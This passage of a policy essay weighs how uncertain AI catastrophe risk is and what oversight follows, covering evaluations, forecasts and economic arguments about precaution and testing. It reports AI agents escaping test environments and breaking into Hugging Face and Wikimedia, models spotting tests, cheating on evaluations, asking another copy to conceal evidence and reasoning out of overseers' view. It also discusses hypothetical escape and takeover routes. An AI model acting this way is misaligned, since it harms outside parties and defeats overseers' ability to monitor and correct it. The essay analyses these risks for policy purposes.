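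Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Self-copying was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it supported opposite conclusions, and an AI's understanding of its own situation was rated "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", and they insist that this rating is not a probability.

The grade measures how strong the evidence is and which way it points, so nobody can multiply it by the cost of a disaster to get an expected loss. Researchers could have run the same flawed experiments on today's models, and the grade would be the same, whether the true chance that developers will lose control of some future system is one in ten or one in 10,000. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight grades into a single estimate, because nobody has a validated account of how the properties interact.

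The grades also depend on who assigns them. The graders say a stricter rater would call six of the properties speculative, and a more generous one would call independent action and strategic deception "highly plausible". The graders chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking results, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Models that recognise a test

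The verdict on models' understanding of their own situation already looks dated. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as such understanding. Some of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed asked whether models know facts about themselves, which is a different skill from spotting a test. Spotting a test matters to evaluators because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will produce good results that don't show how it behaves in real use.

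One remedy is to read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI let METR read this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and shared reports of incidents inside the company. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because it thought a company able to catch cheating would probably also catch something worse. So if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

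Models' reasoning may also become harder to read. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The harness that produced its highest score preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

### No catastrophes to count

General-purpose AI has been in wide use only since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in two every year, there would be a one-in-16 chance of getting through four years without one. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 1 per cent a year. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which makes little sense for a technology that changes within months.

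Smaller incidents are more common and provide some evidence. If developers reported every occasion on which an agent left its test environment, researchers could work out how often this happens and whether the rate is rising. They would still need a theory of how an escape could lead to a catastrophe, and they have no cases of that to study. Experts rely instead on personal judgements, which differ widely.

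### What only the developer knows

Some facts are uncertain only to outsiders. Before July 2026, OpenAI had internal warnings about its agents that would have been useful to Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Even outsiders who are given access work on the developers' terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

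METR also thinks that tests before release cannot show whether models are simply learning to evade a company's monitoring. An outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check that.

### The comparison with aviation and medicine

One reply is that every technology starts with poor risk estimates, and AI may simply be at that early stage. Early airlines could not predict how many passengers would die in crashes, and for most of history doctors could not say which of their treatments did more harm than good. Both fields improved with practice. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it failed, and traced the accidents to metal fatigue. Designers applied this finding to later aircraft. Doctors learned to run controlled trials, such as the British trial of streptomycin against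 tuberculosis, published in 1948.

This reply is a good one for accidents small enough to learn from, such as the breach of Hugging Face, where the victim recovered and investigators could read the agents' messages. It is weaker for a disaster too large to risk repeating. It also assumes that the technology under study changes slowly. An airliner flies for decades, so one year's accidents help to predict the next year's. But by the time Hong and colleagues published their results, developers had already replaced many of the models in the trial.

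Estimates of aviation risk improved because investigators could examine the wreckage and the manufacturer's records. Anyone who expects estimates of AI risk to improve in the same way has a reason to support giving investigators similar access to AI developers.

### What more testing or access could settle

Auditors can help only with uncertainty that more testing or better access would reduce. Most sources of uncertainty can be only partly reduced in these ways.

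| Source of uncertainty | What testing or access could reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended uses | Records of real use would show harms that have already begun | Uses that nobody has thought of yet |
| Scores that depend on the method | Testers could try several harnesses and publish the score under each scoring rule | Whether somebody will find a better set-up after release |
| Tests that may not carry over | Larger trials could use current models and more skilled participants | What a determined attacker would achieve |
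| Models that recognise tests | Auditors could read the models' reasoning and watch them in real use | Whether a well-behaved model is hiding something |
| No past catastrophes | Compulsory incident reports would give a count of near misses | How often a near miss becomes a catastrophe |
| Facts that only developers hold | Legal access would settle many of them quickly | Facts that the developer has overlooked too |

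Better science, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings, may reduce some of the remaining uncertainty, but audits cannot resolve all of it. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no researcher could responsibly run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties, because that would mean letting a model actually try to escape. Bengio traced much of the disagreement about severe risks to different expectations of how fast AI will advance and what society will do to limit the danger, neither of which an auditor can observe by examining this year's model.

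In the hypothetical release worth $100 million, the break-even point was a one-in-150 chance of disaster. Suppose a disaster could begin only if an agent broke out of its test environment. An auditor could run the agent repeatedly, and about 450 runs without a break-out would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 150 leads to a break-out. This test is feasible, and a developer whose agent failed it would learn something important. But customers would run the agent millions of times, perhaps under conditions it could distinguish from the test. The auditor would also still not know what share of break-outs end in disaster.

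## Are the external costs catastrophic or modest?

The disagreement over the size of AI's external costs is largely about how often an agent that breaks out of a test would go on to cause a disaster. An auditor can't measure that rate by counting break-outs. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to cause harms like those of earlier technologies, which can be severe but which ordinary institutions can limit.

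### The route to catastrophe

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a route to catastrophe that starts with AI research. The route has four steps: AI becomes far more capable, people hand it more of the work, they lose control of it or somebody misuses it, and nobody can undo the damage. The 22 co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

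The first step is already under way on a small scale. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026. In August they completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI took over the rest and matched human experts, Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would write better AI software, which would increase their number and speed.

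Whether this loop accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much new work as the last, but the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1 − r). Each doubling therefore takes 29 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.5, the same time if r is 1, and 41 per cent more time if r is 0.5.

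Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no bottlenecks intervened, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months. They admit that the data are limited and that bottlenecks could slow progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Computing power is a bigger doubt, because if experiments need more of it in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce explosive progress.

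The second and third steps concern control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. They could use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A system with the wrong goals could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape its containment. People could also misuse AI to cause harm. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture and inject each dose of a vaccine.

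A catastrophe differs from an accident such as the breach of Hugging Face because it is irreversible, whereas Hugging Face's staff could shut the agents out and rebuild. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents might establish themselves permanently on computers their developer cannot reach and act against human interests. At the extreme, they write, this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

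They don't give a probability for this sequence, and they name several things that could interrupt it. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, physical experiments would still take time, and AI could also speed up safety research. Their evidence is much better for the first step than for the last two, where they rely on the Hugging Face breach and on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

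### The route to ordinary harms

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they think that benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, and that this takes decades because companies must build products and then reorganise their work around them. Factory owners, for instance, saw little gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. An August 2024 survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

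Slow adoption would give people time to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and takes the order so literally that it breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a power station. They expect companies to behave this way mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

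For the failures that still occur, they rely on resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, in email filters, browsers and staff training. These defences would work against both a human criminal and an AI system that had escaped control.

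The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly does not apply to attackers. Derek Thompson makes this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but takes a darker view of the dangers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic, because automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and became a standard part of defence. But they expect a rough transition, with real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids that have weak defences.

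LeCun disputes an earlier step in the argument for catastrophe. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. In 2024 he wrote that people should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worry urgently about controlling systems smarter than themselves. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines. He may be right about the desire to dominate, but that gives outsiders little protection, because AI agents can do harm while pursuing other goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked.

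Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation as such. They observe that dangerous races between companies were common in meatpacking, mining and aviation because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others. In their account, the races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. People who expect AI to be a normal technology can therefore accept premise 3, that developers have too little reason to find out about harm to others or to hold back. They do reject the claim that the harm is likely to be catastrophic.

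### Moderate harms that add up

A third possibility is that no single event is catastrophic but the total harm is very large. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent system that seizes control, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller failures gradually weaken institutions until society can no longer withstand a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of the accumulative view. They expect the most important harms to include inequality, lost jobs, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and call them extremely serious though unlikely to threaten human survival.

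Small incidents can add up to a large total cost. If a thousand incidents a week each cost outsiders $200,000, the annual total would be about $10 billion, far more than the $150 million expected cost of the hypothetical release. RAND similarly argues that AI's value to nations will depend on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

Small incidents are also easy to miss. Willison (2026) relays a statement from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, confirming that stray OpenAI agents had edited its sites, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database. The edits seem to have begun in May, and the statement became public in October. The harm was probably small. But a government that looked only for catastrophes would never add up such harms, and testing before release would not reveal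 the total either.

### What the forecasts measure

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term forecasts. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

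The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. At the end, the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon severe harm might come.

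AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more people but in less depth. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53 per cent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely, which the survey defined as AI doing most research and making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents could expect this and still think it would end well.

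Only the first three forecasts in this table concern catastrophe.

| Forecast | What it concerns | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent (superforecasters), 3 per cent (AI experts) |
| The institute's follow-up, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12 per cent (sceptics), 20 per cent (worried group) |
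| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | 5 per cent (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | By 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Speed of progress once AI does most research | 53 per cent of respondents think an explosion at least 50 per cent likely |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI able to complete months-long AI research projects | By mid-2028, on "tentative extrapolations" |

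Forecasters can give very different probabilities of catastrophe without differing enormously on any one step. Suppose a worried forecaster gives the four steps chances of 80, 50, 30 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives a 3.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. A sceptic who gives 30, 20, 5 and 10 per cent gets 0.03 per cent, which is 120 times lower.

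Some of the tournament's other forecasts can now be checked. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to discount their views about how fast AI will improve, but it is little evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

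### How far to trust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these probabilities should guide policy. In their view, a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the car accidents that insurers count, or a precise model of how the event comes about, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the figures are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. A cost-benefit calculation would also require an estimate of how much each policy helps, and for some policies people disagree about whether the effect is good or bad.

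The AI Impacts survey supports their doubts. Different researchers answered differently worded versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about AI advances in general, but 10 per cent when it was only about people's inability to control AI. The second danger is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. If narrowing the question can double the answer, a regulator should not base a tax or a licensing threshold on that answer.

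They also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strong against a ban based on someone's guess of a 20 per cent risk, but weaker against a duty to report accidents, which restricts companies much less and which a sceptic can support for other reasons.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question.

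The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to setting speculative risks aside as a category. The asteroid example supports that objection. Astronomers responded to the 2 per cent estimate by pointing telescopes at the asteroid, even though the true figure might have been zero, and a higher estimate would have given them more reason to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also want research on AI risk and call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate" goal of policy, so they are closer to their critics on the need to investigate than the word "speculative" suggests.

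They say their own forecast describes the "median outcome" and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. But expected costs can depend more on unlikely outcomes than on the median one. The invented release has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $15 billion, so its median outcome is no disaster, yet it leaves society worse off in expectation. They could therefore be right about the most likely future and still have said little about the expected harm.

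A government that avoids numbers still has to judge how likely disaster is. If it allows that release because it thinks the benefits outweigh the danger, it is acting as if the chance of disaster is below one in 150. The critique is better read as a warning against using a figure such as 5 per cent in a calculation as if someone had measured it. The surveys still show that many people who know the field cannot rule catastrophe out, and premise 2 relies on them only for that.

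### What 2026 has tested

The first disagreement that events can help settle is about speed. In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, eventually producing systems that would make its critics' arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. That description is out of date at least inside Anthropic, where AI writes a large share of the code, although this does not necessarily mean a large gain in productivity. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

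The wider economy looked more as critics of Chan and colleagues had predicted. Thompson noted in the same month that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. AI research has sped up while the economy has changed little. Both sides can cite this as support, because Chan and colleagues expect the change to start inside AI companies and their critics expect it to spread slowly from there.

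The evidence supports the normal view less well on where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deployment, which is partly why they worry less about the speed of research. No customer had adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption did not protect the victims.

The incident also tested their prediction that people would shut down a misbehaving system at once. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in late June, and the attack followed two weeks later. OpenAI did slow down after the attack, and by late September it had paused training of its most capable models, as Stan reports. The company therefore corrected itself as predicted, but only after its mistake had harmed outsiders.

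Defence worked better, and Hugging Face showed resilience by detecting the agents, stopping them within days and recovering. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two opposite readings of the episode. In one, hundreds of agents formed a primitive society that attacked the outside world. In the other, OpenAI ran a careless test with weak barriers, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. The readings are more compatible than they sound, because ordinary security failures let the agents out, and the agents then cooperated on an attack nobody had ordered, which ordinary software does not do.

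Nothing in 2026 tested the last step. No AI system caused damage that people could not repair, but few of those who fear a catastrophe had expected one so soon, so its absence is little evidence against their view. The breach should not move people very far towards expecting one either. Suppose such a breach is twice as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who gave catastrophe a 1 per cent chance should then raise that to about 2 per cent, and someone who gave it 20 per cent to about 33, so they would still disagree almost as sharply as before.

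### What both camps would support

Still, the two camps want many of the same things from government. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement, and complained in May 2026 that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on them. The comparison below takes the worried camp's proposals from the September paper, though others in that camp would go further.

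| Measure | Chan and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, including incidents inside companies | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes, with standard reports on how far AI has taken over AI research | Yes, for developers of high-stakes systems |
| Outside testing and audits | Yes, possibly by auditors stationed inside companies | Yes, with legal protection for independent researchers |
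| Better defences against attacks | Yes, including medical countermeasures | Yes, as the main protection |
| Official approval before release | They suggest considering safety conditions for further development and deployment | No |
| Limits on open models, which anyone can download and run | They make no such proposal | No |

The shared measures don't require agreement about severity. If a law required developers to report every agent that escaped from a test, someone who fears a loss of control would check whether escapes were becoming more frequent or harder to stop, while someone who expects ordinary accidents would use the same reports to find common security mistakes and estimate their yearly cost. Kapoor and Narayanan also support testing by outsiders from universities, non-profit organisations and government.

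The two camps disagree about requiring approval before release because a mistaken policy would do harm whichever camp is right, though the harm would differ. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences would leave a few companies in control of AI, so that a flaw in one model could expose everybody who relied on it. They also doubt that limits on open models would last. In their May essay they said such models were only months behind the best closed ones, and argued that preventing access would require ever stricter controls. If Chan and colleagues are right, however, an intelligence explosion might take only a few months, so a delay of that length could matter a great deal. A widely available model also cannot be recalled, so openness is a poor choice for anyone who expects the next model to be uncontrollable.

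Some testing before release is not in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to letting a government forbid the release. The worried camp has not settled what permission should depend on. In 2024, a group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), from a workshop with 20 participants, noted that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, includes a "speed limit" on the growth of AI's abilities among the options but gives no figure for it.

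The shared list would give a government a good deal of information about what developers are doing, but it does not settle what the government may do with that information. If an audit found that a company's agents regularly escaped and that the company planned to continue, Chan and colleagues would want the power to pause the work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept penalties for companies that fail safety standards in fields such as aviation. They also advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, but do not say what finding should trigger that change.

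## Does uncertainty count for or against oversight?

Governments have to decide how closely to oversee AI developers before anyone knows whether the harm to third parties will be modest or catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule written for chatbots in early 2023 would probably not have covered agents that break into other people's computers. But the clearest evidence that such agents are dangerous came from an attack that had already harmed Hugging Face.

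Supporters of oversight say that nobody can rule out a disaster, and opponents say that nobody has shown one to be likely. Both can be right, but a government can't decide what to do from either claim alone, because a mistaken ban does far more harm than an unnecessary accident report. Economists and lawyers have developed several arguments about how to act in ignorance, and these arguments support some kinds of oversight much better than others.

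### Rare but extreme losses

In the hypothetical release, a small chance of disaster outweighed a likely gain. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning further, arguing that for some dangers the expected loss depends mostly on outcomes so extreme that nobody has data on them.

Suppose that a technology has a one-in-10 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a one-in-100 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss. An analyst who stops at $100 billion gets a total of $300 million, one who continues to $100 trillion gets $600 million, and the total keeps growing as long as the analyst can imagine a larger loss. If each tenfold larger loss were instead 100 times less likely, the total would never reach $112 million, and the analyst could safely ignore the worst cases.

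*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives a reason to expect a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from limited past observations, and the true curve may be wider than they think. Allowing for that possibility raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. More observations of ordinary years help little, because they mainly provide information about ordinary outcomes.

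Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. As the disaster gets worse, its probability falls, but the value of a dollar to the survivors rises faster. The expected value of one more dollar in that future therefore has no upper limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and described it as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

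The infinity disappears if the model limits how large losses can be. Weitzman set the limit by asking how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction, much as economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. With one plausible set of numbers, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99 per cent of all consumption. That rises to 99.9 per cent if society values its survival ten times as highly. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the result of the analysis may depend heavily on which one is used.

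William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. On that assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. But real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

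He also tested how fat the tail is. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person had fallen by more than half in 1.1 per cent of overlapping ten-year periods. Such collapses were common, but larger ones became rare fairly quickly. In his simplified version of the model, the expected loss becomes infinite only if people are far more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This evidence is less reassuring about AI than about most dangers, because a country that collapses can get food and aid from its neighbours, but after a worldwide catastrophe nobody would be left to send them.

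Nordhaus's best objection here is that the theorem does not evaluate any policy. It may show that the expected loss is enormous, but a government needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce that loss. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, their danger would be no reason to spend money on trying. Similarly, an audit of how developers isolate their tests might prevent another breach like Hugging Face's without reducing the chance that a far more capable system escapes permanently. The losses from delaying AI can also have a fat tail, if AI would have helped people to stop a pandemic.

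In a later article on the dispute, Weitzman (2011) says he is more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. Nordhaus grants that extreme events deserve careful attention, and his examples include "robotic enslavement". They agree that an analyst should not leave out the worst outcomes merely because they are hard to estimate. That is a good reason to investigate whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify any particular restriction until somebody shows that the restriction would make a catastrophe less likely.

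### Precaution

The precautionary principle guides governments when scientists cannot determine how likely a serious harm is. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed this form in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under the strong form, nobody could release an AI model until its developer had proved it harmless.

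Some lawyers think the precautionary principle already obliges governments to regulate AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They stress that most experts who warn of extinction say only that it is too uncertain to dismiss, not that it is likely. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

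The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, notably in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that it forbids every course of action, including regulation, because every course carries some risk of serious harm. People who find the principle helpful are usually considering only one of the risks. A country that rejects nuclear power as too dangerous may burn more coal, and a regulator that keeps unsafe medicines off the market may also delay one that would have saved lives.

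The benefits lost by delaying an AI model can be large enough to matter. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 2,000 deaths a year. If a regulator holds it back for a six-month review and it turns out to be safe, 1,000 people will have died who could have been saved. The review is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more lives than that by catching dangerous models. Those 1,000 deaths would also be harder to notice than deaths from an accident, because nobody could say which patients the model would have saved.

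Sunstein's objection does not defeat the weak form of the precautionary principle, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so already requires governments to count forgone benefits. He accepts a narrow "anti-catastrophe" principle for the worst dangers when nobody can assign probabilities to them, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost. But the weak form doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective, and determining that requires some of the missing estimates. Winter and Bullock likewise complain in *Radical Optionality* that precaution offers little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

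### Decisions that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more exact argument for caution in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if people will later learn more about the area's value, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, called option value, because people can still use what they learn.

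Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download, a step it could not reverse. If the model's harms are modest, society gains 10 units, and if they are severe, it loses 100. The chance of severe harm is 5 per cent, so publishing today has an expected value of 4.5 units (95 per cent of 10 minus 5 per cent of 100). If everyone will know in a year which kind of model it is, the developer could wait and publish only if the harms are modest, for an expected gain of 9.5 units (95 per cent of 10). Waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses society less than 5 units. This conclusion does not depend on any special fear of disaster, since the calculation treats gains and losses alike.

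The argument fails if the extra year brings no new knowledge, because publishing would still be worth 4.5 and society would have lost a year of benefits. A pause in development, for example, has option value only if researchers use it to learn something that would change the decision. A rule may also be hard to undo, because companies that have paid to comply may defend it to keep out new competitors. A legislature that wants to keep its options open should therefore worry about permanent laws as well as permanent releases.

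In the usual theory of investment, a company should wait longer when a mistake would cost it more. Competition can remove that reason to wait, as in Tan's model, where each player expects the other to cause the disaster anyway. In the example, therefore, only someone who can make all the developers wait can gain the option value. A government can do that within its own borders, but it gains much less if developers elsewhere publish similar models in the meantime.

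### What a test is worth

Testing a model is usually a faster way to learn whether it is dangerous than waiting a year. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if a test comes first. In the same example, a perfect test would raise the value of the decision from 4.5 to 9.5, so the test is worth up to 5 units.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test catches 70 per cent of the models that would cause severe harm and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that would not. At a 5 per cent chance of severe harm, the possible outcomes are:

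- The model is harmless and passes (85.5 per cent). Releasing it gains 10.
- The model is harmless but the test flags it (9.5 per cent).
- The model is dangerous and the test flags it (3.5 per cent).
- The model is dangerous but passes (1.5 per cent). Releasing it loses 100.

About 27 per cent of flagged models are dangerous. Releasing a flagged model has a 73 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 27 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of almost 20, so society should hold it back. Releasing only the models that pass has an expected value of 8.55 minus 1.5, or 7.05. The test raises the expected value by 2.55, about half as much as a perfect test would.

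The same test is useless to someone who puts the chance of severe harm at 1 per cent, because they would release the model whatever the result. On their estimate, releasing without a test is worth 8.9. Even among flagged models, only 6.6 per cent would be dangerous, and the expected gains from release outweigh the expected losses at any chance below one in 11.

Someone who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 per cent would refuse to release it untested, since releasing it would lose 12 on average. If the model passes the test, that chance falls to 7.7 per cent, low enough for them to release it. Releasing only if the model passes is worth 1.2 on average, compared with 0 for refusing.

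| Chance of severe harm | Best choice without a test | Value with a perfect test | Value with the imperfect test | Gain from the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Release, worth 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | Release, worth 4.5 | 9.5 | 7.05 | 2.55 |
| 20 per cent | Refuse, worth 0 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

People who disagree about how likely severe harm is can therefore agree that a model should be tested, even if some would release it without a test and others would not. For this test, that includes anyone who puts the chance of severe harm between about 1.4 and 23 per cent. People with lower estimates would release the model even after a warning, and people with higher estimates would withhold it even after a pass.

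Better tests are useful across a wider range of starting estimates, but optimists need fewer false alarms, while pessimists need fewer missed dangers. Someone who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 per cent would begin to act on the test's warnings if it wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of harmless models. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent would not trust a pass from the original test, but would trust one from a test that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models. A test with both improvements would be useful to anyone whose estimate is between about 0.6 and 49 per cent.

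The disagreements about AI may be wider still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the sceptics gave an existential catastrophe a 0.12 per cent chance. In the example, someone who thought severe harm that unlikely would act on a warning only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 120 harmless models. They would accept more false alarms if the possible loss were larger. But calls for more testing will not persuade committed sceptics unless the tests are accurate, and the experiments so far give little reason to think they are. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and nobody has measured how often a test for catastrophic abilities gives a false alarm.

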